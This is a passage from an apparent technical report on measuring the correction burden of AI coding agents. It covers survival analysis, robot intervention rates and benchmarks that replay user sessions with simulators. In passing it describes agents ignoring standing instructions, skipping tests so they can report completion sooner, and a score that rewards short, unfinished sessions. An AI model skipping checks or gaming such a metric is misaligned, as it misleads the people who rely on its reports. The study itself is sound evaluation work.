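Nobody can recognize a run until it is complete, so a session that ends after two of the three required opportunities counts as unsettled even if the agent had already learned. This makes agents look slower, especially in short sessions. One solution is to estimate the time to the end of the run instead of its start. For agent A's package manager, this moves the endpoint from turn 8 to turn 14, which is 12 turns after the first correction.

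### When people give up

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that instructions in sessions that ended early would have settled at the same pace as those in sessions that continued. This is plausible if the programmer finished the job or went to lunch, but wrong if the programmer quit because the agent kept breaking the instruction. In that case the worst sessions leave the data early, the better ones are used to estimate how the worst ones would have continued, and the estimated time to settle is too low.

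Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, tested ten models with a simulated user who keeps changing the topics and constraints of its requests and leaves only after three failures in a row. GPT-5, the best of the ten, lasted 19.3 turns on average, and its longest fully correct run averaged 8.8 turns. After a failed turn, it got the next one right 29% of the time, and the other models did worse. The quitting rule lowers this recovery rate, though, because every conversation has to end with three straight failures.

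The team also varied the user's patience. GPT-5 accumulated a score of 7.0, counting partial credit for each turn, when the user quit after one failure, and 17.1 when the user quit after the third. Its lead over Llama 4 Maverick grew from 5 points to 11.9. These models are now old, but measurements from real sessions still depend on how patient the users are.

Recording why each session ended allows giving up to be counted as a separate outcome from settling. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends this approach for agents that can fail in several ways, using the Aalen-Johansen estimator. It also says that evaluations seldom record the data this estimator needs.

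Suppose that in two of the ten invented sessions, those that ended after 4 and 6 turns, the programmer gave up. The Aalen-Johansen estimate is then that by turn 12, 60% of instructions have settled, 20% of programmers have given up, and 20% are still trying. The Kaplan-Meier estimate put the settled share at 73%. The 60% figure is the chance that an instruction settles by turn 12, before the programmer gives up. It doesn't show how long the agent would have taken with a more patient programmer.

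If nobody recorded why the sessions ended, the extreme cases still give a range for the share of the ten instructions that remain unsettled after turn 12. The share would be 50% if none of the five unfinished instructions ever settled, and 10% if each settled right after its session ended. The estimate of 27% lies between these, and the range is wide because there are so few sessions. An experimenter can avoid the problem by paying people to continue for a fixed number of opportunities, or by using a user simulator that never quits, but the result then applies to unusually patient people.

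### Survival analyses of language models

Survival analysis is a set of methods for studying the time until an event. Several recent studies apply it to language models, but the event is usually the model's first failure. None of the studies described here measures how long a model takes to settle after a person's correction, though their designs and the mistakes they reveal are still useful.

In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) started with questions that nine models had answered correctly. They sent up to eight follow-up messages pressing the model to change its answer, for example by claiming that experts disagreed. Conversations in which the model never changed its answer were right-censored at eight rounds. The estimated median time until the model changed its answer was around 4 rounds in the highest-risk conversations and around 8 in the lowest-risk ones. A sudden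 change of content from one message to the next sharply raised the risk that the model would change its answer.

The paper is less convincing on gradual change. It reports that greater total drift in content protects the model, but also describes the high-risk conversations as those with the most total drift. Longer conversations have more time to drift, which could explain at least some of the apparent protection.

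The team also turned its model into a warning system. It raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 test conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and gave a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that didn't. An agent's software might use similar alerts to repeat a standing instruction just before the agent is likely to break it, but the team didn't try acting on the alerts.

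In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. Eight models, all fairly old or small, could claim a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. In about 82% of the 84,540 runs, the model waited to the end. The risk of claiming early was highest at the start, when 6% took the small reward at once. Some models failed mostly early, while for others failures rose again late in the run, so an average would not show when a person most needs to watch.

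Most runs never failed, so the median time to failure is beyond step 20. Bogdanov and colleagues report a median of about 17, but this can't describe the full set of runs. They also give the area under the survival curve, 16.5 steps, which is the average time before failure when every run stops at the limit. This restricted mean is a better summary than the median when fewer than half the runs have failed. It would also suit corrections if every study used the same limit.

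A survival curve can also compare a model before and after training. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) did this for the first unsafe answer in ten-turn conversations, and the trained models stayed safe for longer at both sizes tested.

Such curves are easy to misread, because mixing easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure appear to fall as a task goes on. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks still running are mostly easy. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failure is roughly constant for each minute that a human would need for the work. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord changed his mind after later analyses suggested that the risk falls during a task, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this mixing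 may explain the apparent fall.

Easy instructions tend to settle first, so hard ones make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose half of all instructions have a 50% chance of settling at each opportunity, and the other half have a 10% chance. At the first opportunity, 30% settle. Among those still unsettled after five opportunities, only 12% settle at the next, even though no instruction has become harder. A programmer looking at the pooled figures might wrongly conclude that repeated correction makes agents less likely to follow an instruction.

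According to Zhao, running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations, but only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Short and long coding sessions may differ in the same way, which is another reason to be careful about substituting one for the other.

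### How few corrections could be enough

An agent may need several corrections because an instruction is ambiguous. "Run the tests before reporting that you are done" leaves at least four questions open. Does it mean all the tests, or only those for the changed code? Does it cover edits to documentation? Does it cover progress reports? Must the agent run the tests again after a last small fix? With two possible answers to each of these four questions, the instruction has 16 possible readings.

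Nick Littlestone's mistake-bound model, from 1988, gives a limit on how many corrections an ideal learner would need. The learner keeps a list of all 16 readings, and at each opportunity it does what most of them require. If the person corrects it, the majority was wrong, so the learner crosses those readings off. Each correction removes at least half of the list, leaving at most 8, then 4, then 2, then 1. The learner therefore needs at most

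log₂ 16 = 4 corrections

This is a worst case, and a lucky learner needs fewer corrections. The limit is on the number of corrections, not on time. If the first edit to documentation comes at turn 50, the learner may make its last mistake there, after a long run of opportunities where it complied, so even an ideal learner can look settled too early.

The limit depends on the person correcting consistently. The programmer missed the skipped tests at turn 15, so a learner that takes silence as approval would have permanently ruled out every reading that required tests there, including the right one. A learner that only lowered its confidence in those readings could recover the right one, but it would need more corrections.

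The rule also has to stay the same. If the programmer changes it once, the learner may need up to four corrections for each version, or eight in total. Users do revise their instructions, and Zhou and colleagues' tool allows for this.

Perfect memory is the least realistic assumption. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, simulated users corrected agents on one set of tasks, and the agents then did new tasks without further corrections. With no memory, the agents violated between 38% and 100% of the users' preferences, depending on the model and the tasks. With TellOnce, the best tool tested, they still violated between 13% and 69%.

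Even a learner that remembers everything can fail to act on what it knows. McMillan's "// @tracked" instruction has essentially one reading, so the limit is log₂ 1 = 0 corrections, yet agents broke it at least once in about two-thirds of the sessions. Agent A also needed a second correction about the package manager, although "use pnpm, not npm" leaves little to interpret. When an agent needs more corrections than an instruction's ambiguity can explain, an automatic check will probably help more than explaining the instruction again.

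## Intervention rates in robots that learn from corrections

When explaining an instruction again doesn't help, another option is to retrain the agent on the correction. Robotics labs do this routinely, and they measure how much help the robot still needs after each round of training. The usual method is interactive imitation learning, which works like this:

1. A person steers the robot through the task, and engineers train a policy on the recordings. A policy is the learned rule that picks the robot's next action from its camera images and sensor readings.
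2. The robot attempts the task by itself while a person supervises.
3. When the robot goes wrong, the person takes over, puts things right and may hand back control.
4. The recorded correction joins the training data.
5. Engineers retrain the policy, and the robot tries again.

Demonstrations alone aren't enough because they mostly show the task going well. Corrections start from situations where the robot has already made a mistake, such as knocking a cup sideways. No demonstration covered that situation, so the robot's next action is likely to be wrong too.

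In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to place a nut on a peg, among other tasks. They started with 100 demonstrations and ran five rounds of 50 supervised attempts. When the attempts began from random positions, corrections fell from about 30% of the recorded steps in the first round to 12% in the fifth.

### Who decides when to step in

In a human-gated scheme, such as HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over, and the intervention rate does not include the time they spend watching. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) introduced Sirius, a human-gated system that learns from takeovers while the robot is in use, and identified the mental burden of monitoring as a problem for future work.

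In a robot-gated scheme, such as ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for several robots at once. The system compares each attempt in progress with the demonstrations, and if they differ too much, it queues a request for the next free operator.

Here the count of human-controlled steps leaves out most of the effort of answering needless requests. An operator who drops other work, sees that nothing is wrong and hands back control loses time but adds almost nothing to the count. In one test, which involved hanging a mug on a holder, the alarm went off in 18% of the successful attempts. One of these alarms came when the robot was just slow to grasp the mug. The alarm also missed 22% of the failed attempts, which nobody will correct if the operators have stopped watching.

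### Two rates that can disagree

Robotics papers usually report either the person's share of all steps, as with the web agents, or the number of takeovers per episode (one attempt at the task). Methods can rank in opposite orders on the two rates. Hoque and colleagues trained a simulated robot to put a ring over a peg, and counted takeovers and actions in the successful training episodes.

| Method | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Human share of steps | Success alone after training |
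|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 18% | 24% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 42% | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger needed less than a quarter as many takeovers, but the person did more than twice as much of the work. Whether the total burden was lighter depends on how much each switch of control adds, as in the burden formula given earlier. The extra work may have been worthwhile, since the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded on its own three times as often.

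The number of takeovers and the human share of steps can both fall, but by different amounts. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared its own learning method with another on a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. Its method needed 17 takeovers during training, 53% fewer than the other method's 36. The human share of steps was only 28% lower, at 18.1% compared with 25.2%. If the training runs were equally long, the average takeover lasted about 50% longer with the paper's method.

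### Falling rates and what they leave out

Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius on four real tasks, including pouring marbles and folding a towel. Each task had three rounds of attempts, with retraining after the first and second. ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points and Sirius's by 8.8. ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9 points, more than four times Sirius's gain.

ARMADA's larger fall is less impressive because its rate started higher. After a failure, its robot backs up to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, which adds human work in the first round. If one method's rate falls from 60% to 37% and another's from 30% to 21%, the first improves more but still needs more help. The paper describes the result as a more than twofold reduction, but this compares the two methods' falls and doesn't mean that ARMADA's rate halved. Any report of a falling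 rate should include the starting and final levels.

A low intervention rate isn't always the aim. When Yu and colleagues ran three robots at once, the operators spent more than twice as much time intervening as with one robot. The researchers counted this as a success because it produced more training data in the same 20 minutes, but the operators' burden per minute was higher.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduced human work by automating many of the takeovers. It added a module to HiL-SERL, a human-gated reinforcement learning method in which the robot learns from the success or failure of its attempts as well as from corrections. The module estimates how close the robot is to finishing. If the estimate stalls or drops for long enough, the module takes control and steers the robot toward a better position, chosen from a memory of past interventions.

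Across five tasks, the human share of steps fell from 34.3% with HiL-SERL alone to 14.6% with the module, a 57% reduction. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but with only 100 test attempts (20 per task), the difference could be due to chance.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, compared the two methods again on three of the original tasks and two new ones, with 60 test attempts per task.

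| | HiL-SERL: success | HiL-SERL: human share | UniIntervene: success | UniIntervene: human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 81% | 34.3% | 88% | 14.6% |
| Later comparison | 83.7% | 54.0% | 83.7% | 18.8% |

The gain in success disappeared in the second comparison, but the reduction in human work remained. HiL-SERL's intervention rate for wiping a whiteboard rose from 30.5% to 63.1%, while UniIntervene's was 10.9% both times. UniIntervene's rate for inserting a tube was also identical in the two papers, which suggests that the team may have reused its old figures and measured only HiL-SERL again. If so, the second comparison isn't a full replication. Since HiL-SERL's rate more than doubled on the same kind of task, intervention rates probably depend heavily on the operator and the setup, which makes them hard to compare across papers.

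The newer system of Lin and colleagues reduced the human share to 0.77%, with 89.7% success. But people and automatic helpers together still controlled 56% of the steps during training. One of the helpers is a program structured around the particular task, and success fell to zero on the two tasks where the team removed it. The 0.77% doesn't include the work of preparing this program. The person at the controls did have little to do, but the low figure doesn't show that the robot was learning with little help.

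The robot became more independent over time. On a task that involved moving a ring, its own policy controlled it 36% of the time early in training and 91% at the end, while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. An average over all of training would not show this change.

### Adjusting for how often the robot fails

A robot that fails less should need less help, so a falling intervention rate may only repeat what the success rate already shows. Ankile and colleagues therefore also report the human share of steps divided by the policy's failure rate:

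failure-adjusted burden = human share of steps / (1 − success rate)

The success rate comes from separate test attempts in which nobody intervenes. Take two invented policies:

| | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help | 60% | 90% |
| Failure rate | 40% | 10% |
| Human share of steps | 20% | 10% |
| Failure-adjusted burden | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5 | 0.10 / 0.10 = 1.0 |

Total human work fell to a half while failures fell to a quarter, so the work per failure doubled. The remaining failures may be harder to fix, or the operator may have become quicker to step in. The operator benefits from the lower total either way. The work per failure is more useful to an engineer, who may want to know why the help hasn't fallen as fast as the failures.

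The supervised attempts may also be harder than the test attempts, and in this study some were harder on purpose. The researchers had noticed that failures cluster at certain starting positions. In one example, 25% of the positions accounted for 95% of a policy's failures. Their method, Mulligan, therefore starts some attempts from positions where the robot has just failed, and others from positions it has rarely or never tried.

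On the nut task, the human share was similar with Mulligan and with random starting positions, but from the third round the adjusted burden was higher with Mulligan. Ankile and colleagues say this is consistent with Mulligan's starting positions being harder. They caution that the adjusted burden also depends on how long interventions last and on the failure rate used as the divisor, so it doesn't directly measure how likely the robot was to fail from those positions.

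Dividing by the failure rate becomes a serious problem as robots improve. In 50 test attempts, a robot with a 90% success rate fails only 5 times, and its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. The adjusted burden for the later policy above could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the apparent doubling could be noise. The margins of error in the paper's charts leave out this uncertainty because they are calculated as if the failure rate were exact.

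The human share also excludes some of the operator's work. After a serious mistake, such as dropping the object, the operator corrects it, resets the scene, and demonstrates the whole task from the same starting position. Ankile and colleagues don't count these demonstrations toward the share, though they made up 24 of the 100 episodes in the second round of a task that involved pressing a rope into two clips. Including them would raise the human share from about 42% to 52%, based on the paper's counts of recorded steps.

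With an operator ready to help, the robot completed 98% of the 1,009 supervised episodes that it started itself, and at least 90% in every round, so most of the work got done while the robot learned. The random-start attempts also had a 98% completion rate, so this isn't an advantage of Mulligan. These rates are also weak evidence of the robot's own ability, because they include episodes in which the operator helped. On the rope task, the best policy completed only 34% of its test attempts alone.

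### Do takeovers mark errors?

These rates are easier to interpret if people take over when the robot makes an error and then do something better. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether people do this by having eight people familiar with steering robots remotely supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The team had already trained a strong reference policy for each task, so they could estimate how close the robot was to success at any moment and how good each possible action was.

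Just before a takeover, the robot's latest action was about as good as at other times, but progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. People seem to step in when they have lost patience with a series of actions, so the takeover doesn't mark the moment of the error. The paper describes participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If those were their instructions, they partly explain the finding.

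Stalled progress is also a weak predictor. On held-out data, a model based on it detected 61% of the moments when people were intervening, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. That was still better than the 8% from random guessing and the 11% from a model that used only the robot's current action.

The corrections varied in quality. Depending on the participant, 52% to 70% of the human actions were better than the robot's action at the same point. By the end of 30% of takeovers, the robot was further from success than when the person took control. The number of interventions is therefore a noisy measure of the number of robot errors.

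These figures may understate the participants' judgement. Their control device could move, open and close the gripper but not rotate it. The reference policy also did each task in a particular way, such as grasping an object from the left, so a person who had good reason to grasp it from the right could have scored badly.

Even skilled operators vary, though. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 human demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot. People acted consistently when picking up the knot, but much less so in the parts that required precision, where a robot is also likely to need help.

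### What carries over to language agents

Most language agents don't retrain during a session, so a falling correction rate means something different for them than for the robots. The nut-placing robot needed less help in the fifth round after four rounds of retraining, and tests without an operator could check whether it had improved. If agent A needed fewer corrections in the second half of its hour, its model would not have changed. The agent might still be following earlier corrections that were in the conversation, but the work might also have become easier, or the programmer might have stopped checking. The robot results are more comparable to results from successive versions of a model that a developer trains on users' corrections.

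The distinction between human-gated and robot-gated schemes carries over to AI agents. Interruptions are human-gated, while approval prompts and clarifying questions make the scheme partly robot-gated. The hidden notes that Nanda and colleagues' system gave to Meta's coding agent correspond to automatic repairs.

Both rates are useful for language agents as long as the share is measured in minutes rather than steps. A robot's control steps are all about the same length, but a coding agent's step may be a quick file read or a ten-minute test run.

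The failure-adjusted burden is harder to transfer because it needs a failure rate that doesn't depend on the person's corrections. Agent A's five corrections took 10 of the 60 minutes, or 17%. Its error rate per opportunity, which can stand in for the failure rate, was 0.40, and dividing by it gives an adjusted burden of 0.42. Someone who knew only about the errors that the programmer corrected would use an error rate of 0.33 and get 0.50. Leaving out the error that the programmer missed makes the burden per failure look higher, although the programmer did no extra work. Roboticists avoid this by testing the robot alone, with a clear standard for success, but a coding session rarely has such a test or standard.

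The finding about stalled progress may also transfer poorly to coding agents. A robot with its ring wedged against a peg is visibly stuck, and so is a coding agent that keeps repeating a failed command. But an agent that skips the tests can report sooner that it is done, so a person who steps in only when progress stalls would not correct that mistake.

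## Comparing agents by replaying recorded sessions

A robotics lab can give two robots the same task and compare how much help each one needs, but a coding session happens only once, with one person and one agent. In the collection that Baumann and colleagues published, only one system answered each prompt, so the data do not show how another agent would have done.

Correction rates from everyday use don't fill this gap, because they also depend on who the users are and what they are working on. If people save their hardest problems for the agent they trust most, the best agent could have the highest correction rate. Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded differences between users and tasks.

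Random assignment solves this problem. Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, lets people work with agents on its website and picks the model for each session at random, so no model should get more than its share of hard tasks or fussy users. Its "steerability" measure is based on whether users accept the agent's fix after a correction, so it reflects how well corrections work but not how many the agent needed. Random assignment also needs a lot of traffic. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week, far more than a team comparing agents on its own kind of work is likely to have.

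A cheaper option is to replay a recorded session. The researcher restores the code to its original state and gives a new agent the same opening request. A language model, called a user simulator, then plays the user for the rest of the conversation.

### Why the old messages can't be resent

The simplest replay would send the person's recorded messages to the new agent in their original order. In agent A's invented session, the programmer wrote "use pnpm, not npm" after turn 2. If the new agent had used pnpm from the start, this message would correct an error it hadn't made. If it broke something that agent A had left alone, none of the recorded messages would address it. Every agent would also receive the same five corrections, however well it worked, so the number of corrections could not be used to compare them.

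The simulator therefore has to predict what this person would have said to the new agent. The simulated messages won't fit what that agent did if they follow the recording too closely, but if they depart too far from it, they no longer represent the same person asking for the same work.

### SWE-Together

SWE-Together, which Wu and colleagues at Meta released in June 2026, closely follows the recorded sessions. Its 109 tasks were built from a pool of 11,260 sessions, of which fewer than 1% were selected. Each selected session had several real user messages, a public and fairly mature code repository, and changes written mostly by the agent. The team also excluded sessions whose main result depended on outside systems, such as those about deploying software. Because of this selection, the tasks are better for comparing agents than for estimating how much correction agents need in everyday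 work.

For each task, the simulator has a description of what the user wanted and the conditions under which the user would send each later message. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator reads a summary of the agent's work and either sends a message or, by default, stays silent. For example, if the recorded user complained that a fix had broken the login page, the simulator would make this complaint only if the new agent's fix also broke the page.

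Another language model labels the simulator's messages. A correction says that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. A nudge only hints at a problem, as in "are you sure that works on a phone?" The score for one run is

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

Two corrections and three nudges would score 2.6. The team weighted each nudge at 0.2 because it considers nudges milder than corrections, but it didn't measure the effort they take.

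Wu and colleagues ran seven models twice on each task. A run counted as a success if a language-model judge scored it at least 0.85 out of 1 for meeting the task's goals.

| Model | Successful runs | User Correction per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 | 24.5 |
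| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 | 36.2 |

The correlation between success and User Correction was −0.92, so the more successful models generally needed less correction.

### Does User Correction add anything to the success rate?

The correlation of −0.92 means that a model's success rate accounts for about 85% of the variation in its User Correction (−0.92 squared is 0.85), so User Correction may not be worth measuring separately.

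With only seven models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.55 to −0.99. Leaving out MiniMax-2.7 weakens the observed correlation to −0.81. The four models ranked second to fifth differ by only 0.06 in User Correction, and the two more successful ones needed slightly more correction. Two runs per task are too few to draw firm conclusions from such small differences. If the counts vary from run to run about as much as random events would, the margin of error for each model is roughly ±0.17.

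Some of the correlation also follows from the design. The goals and the simulator's messages come from the same recording, so an agent that leaves out a request can lose points and receive a correction for the same omission.

User Correction therefore adds little to the ranking of these seven models. It may be more useful for comparing two agents on the tasks both completed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 would be a good first pair because they tied on both measures. GPT-5.5 took less than half as long as Claude Opus 4.6, though server speed may explain part of the difference.

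### Modeling what the user wanted

SWE-WhatIf (Kim et al., November 2026) gives the simulator more freedom. The simulator works from a model of the user's intents (the results or information the user wanted) instead of a list of messages. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it, and many have conditions that must hold before the user would raise it.

In one recorded session, a user asked for a small change to a command-line tool and then had the agent review it. The review suggested adding a short hint for users of the tool, and the user told the agent to add it if the change was small. The intent model therefore has the simulator ask for a hint only if a review suggests one. In one replay, the new agent's review didn't suggest a hint, so the simulator never asked for one. In another, the review did, and the simulator asked for it.

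The simulator takes three steps after each turn:

1. A language model judges which criteria and conditions the agent's work has met.
2. The software updates the list of intents, marking which ones the user could now raise, has already raised, no longer wants or has given up on.
3. A language model chooses what to say and writes it in the recorded user's style.

The simulator drops an intent if none of its criteria change for four turns. Building an intent model cost about $3, and each simulated turn cost less than one cent.

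To test whether the simulator adapts sensibly, Kim and colleagues listed the actions that users had objected to in 89 recorded sessions. One user, for example, might have objected when the agent committed every change without asking which ones to include. They then ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 with instructions to repeat those actions, and again with instructions to avoid them. With a good simulator, the agent told to avoid them should do better, because it gives the user less to object to. They compared the results using a score that combines success with the number of messages.

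With SWE-WhatIf's simulator, the avoiding agent won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied the rest, for a win rate of 66.3%, counting each tie as half a win. This result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). With SWE-Together's simulator, the win rate was 55.6%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). In a quarter of the tasks with that simulator, the avoiding agent achieved more but also received more messages.

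This is good evidence that SWE-WhatIf's simulator responds to the difference between the agents. The evidence that it responds better than SWE-Together's simulator is weaker, because the team tested whether each win rate differed from chance but not whether the two win rates differed from each other.

### Realistic messages can hide corrections

Wu and colleagues had already checked whether their simulator resembled real users. Four people compared pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulator, and judged which user was real. They chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgments (confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

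This test could miss a problem that Kim and colleagues found, in which the simulator lets the agent carry on where the real user stepped in, or keeps the session going after the real user had stopped. At least one such passive turn occurred in 96% of replays with SWE-Together's simulator, compared with 6% with their own simulator.

Both findings can be true, because a test of whether messages look human doesn't measure whether the simulator objects to the same things the real programmer would. For example, "OK, continue" looks like something a programmer would write, even at a point where this programmer would have objected.

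The 96% figure probably overstates the problem. A replay counts toward it after a single passive turn, and continuing a session for too long doesn't necessarily hide an error. A language model assigned the labels, and its agreement with a human labeller was only fair to good (kappa of 0.65). Kim and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own simulator.

Passivity is still a serious problem for measuring correction burden. Suppose the recorded programmer wrote "put back the date field you deleted from the interface file", and three new agents make different mistakes:

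| New agent's error | Simulator with recorded messages | Simulator with an intent model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the date field | Objects | Objects |
| Adds a function to the interface file | Has no suitable message, so it may say "continue" | Objects, if the model includes "leave the interface file alone" |
| Rewrites comments in other files, which the programmer never mentioned | Says nothing about it | Says nothing about it |

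All three agents made an error the programmer might have objected to, but User Correction may record only the first agent's. In the earlier identity, the simulator's detection rate therefore depends on how closely the new agent's errors match the old agent's. An agent can seem to need less correction because its errors differ from the old agent's.

An intent model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator ignores anything the recording has no evidence for. It also treats the user's silence as acceptance, so skipping the tests could look acceptable because the programmer didn't object at turn 15.

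The simulator reads every command and result, while a real user may only skim them, and its attention to the instructions in its model doesn't fade as the session goes on. This makes differences between agents easier to attribute to the agents, although the correction counts may be higher than a real person's would be.

In 52% of replays, SWE-WhatIf's simulator also asked for work that the real user never requested, such as another round of checks. These requests add messages that aren't the agent's fault.

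Independent evidence also suggests that simulators are too easy on agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people do 165 customer-service tasks with an agent, then compared their behavior with that of 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to change course after an agent's error without objecting. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The gap was smaller for reactions to errors (88.1 for GPT-5.1 and 93.5 for people) than for writing style. The participants were customers rather than programmers, but the results point in the same direction as those of Kim and colleagues.

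### A score that can reward unfinished work

SWE-Together reports success and User Correction separately. SWE-WhatIf combines success and burden into one number:

score = success × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1)

Success is the share of the task's goals that the agent met. The message counts leave out the opening request. An agent's score equals its success rate if it needs as many messages as the recorded agent, and is higher if it needs fewer.

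Suppose the real user sent 5 messages. Agent B meets 90% of the goals after 8 messages, and agent C meets 40% after 1 message.

| | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Simulated messages | 8 | 1 |
| Multiplier | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/2 = 3 |
| Score | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Agent C scores twice as high despite completing less than half of the work. The score leaves out the effort the person would still need to finish the job, by hand or with more messages. In SWE-WhatIf, an agent can't normally end the session early, because the simulator continues as long as it finds unmet criteria and the agent is making progress. But if the simulator wrongly accepts unfinished work, the agent gains points for a short session even though it loses points for not completing the task.

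The multiplier also makes averages hard to interpret. On the 35 tasks where no request depended on events during the session, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both met 71.9% of the goals, with averages of 5.5 and 5.6 messages, but they scored 86.3 and 79.4. The difference of 0.1 messages can't explain this gap by itself. The gap probably exists because a few very short replays have a large effect on the average. If an agent needs no further messages on a task that had 5 in the real session, its success is multiplied by six.

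Scores for different groups of tasks aren't comparable either, because the multiplier depends on how much the recorded user wrote. Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 71.6% of the goals on those 35 tasks and scored 70.6. On the other 23 tasks, it met fewer of the goals (55.1%) but scored higher (89.2), with almost the same number of messages.

The simplest fix is to report success and burden separately, and to compare burden only on tasks that both agents completed. If agent B completes a task after 8 messages and agent C stops partway, agent C's message count is right-censored, like an instruction that hasn't settled when a session ends, so a smaller count doesn't mean agent C would have needed fewer messages to finish.

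If a single number is necessary, subtracting a cost for each message makes the trade-off visible:

score = success − cost per message × messages

With a penalty of 0.02 per message, agent B scores 0.9 − 0.16 = 0.74 and agent C scores 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.38. Agent C scores higher only if the penalty is above 0.5/7, or about 0.07. A person would then have to be willing to give up about 7% of the task's goals to avoid sending one message. Some people might be, but the assumption is stated openly, so readers can challenge it.

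Counting only corrections would also help. Kim and colleagues measure burden by counting every message after the opening request, so answering the agent's question or asking for the next feature counts as much as repeating a correction. A passive "continue" also counts, although it adds nothing to User Correction.

### Ranking five models

Kim and colleagues used their simulator to compare five models, each with one replay of 58 tasks.

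| Model | Goals met | Messages | Score | Arena's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 6.4 | 81.6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1% | 6.7 | 78.0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 6.3 | 77.2 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.9% | 6.2 | 71.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 7.1 | 66.2 | 4 |

The last column comes from Arena's sessions with real users. Kim and colleagues point out that SWE-WhatIf's ranking agrees with Arena's better than SWE-Together's does, with a rank correlation of 0.80 against 0.60. However, five models make only ten pairs. SWE-WhatIf's ranking matches Arena's on nine pairs and SWE-Together's on eight, so the two correlations differ because of a single pair.

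Ranking the models by goals met gives the same order as Arena. Adjusting for messages moves GPT-6 Luna above Kimi K3, so the order no longer matches. Those two models are less than one percentage point apart in goals met, so this could be luck. But the comparison with Arena gives no reason to think the adjustment improves the ranking.

The best model also depended on how the user worked. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on tasks where no request depended on events during the session, but fourth on tasks where the user might react to events such as a failing test. The success rates support at least part of this difference in rank. GPT-6 Sol matched Claude Opus 5.5 on the first kind of task, but met 46.6% of the goals on the second kind, compared with 55.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

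GPT-6 Sol also ranked first when the opening request was detailed, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first when it was brief. With detailed requests, the two GPT models met slightly fewer goals than the two Claude models but needed fewer messages. The Claude models also met more goals with brief requests. A developer who writes long specifications could reasonably choose a different agent from one who works things out along the way. Each group had only 23 to 35 tasks, so the exact rankings may change with more data.

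### Replaying people's own sessions

If the best agent depends on the user, people may want to compare agents on their own work. Kim and colleagues tried this with 16 users of coding agents, six of whom had non-technical jobs. Each person supplied a recorded session and predicted how three agents would rank on it. They then read replays of part of the session without knowing which agent had produced each one.

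After the replays, 14 of the 16 participants ranked the agents differently from their predictions, and 10 had a new first choice. Twelve said that a smaller, cheaper model had been good enough. The study didn't follow up on whether the participants' new choices worked better.

The participants also rated their simulated selves' messages, marking 49% as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Three people said that the simulator kept insisting on things they would have let go. For example, one simulator kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access. Such persistence would raise the message count.

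Each replay lasted at most three simulated replies, so it could show little about whether an agent would keep following a correction. The agents also worked with files reconstructed from the recording, without the project's installed software or a network connection, which may have hidden differences between the agents.

### A user who reveals the task gradually

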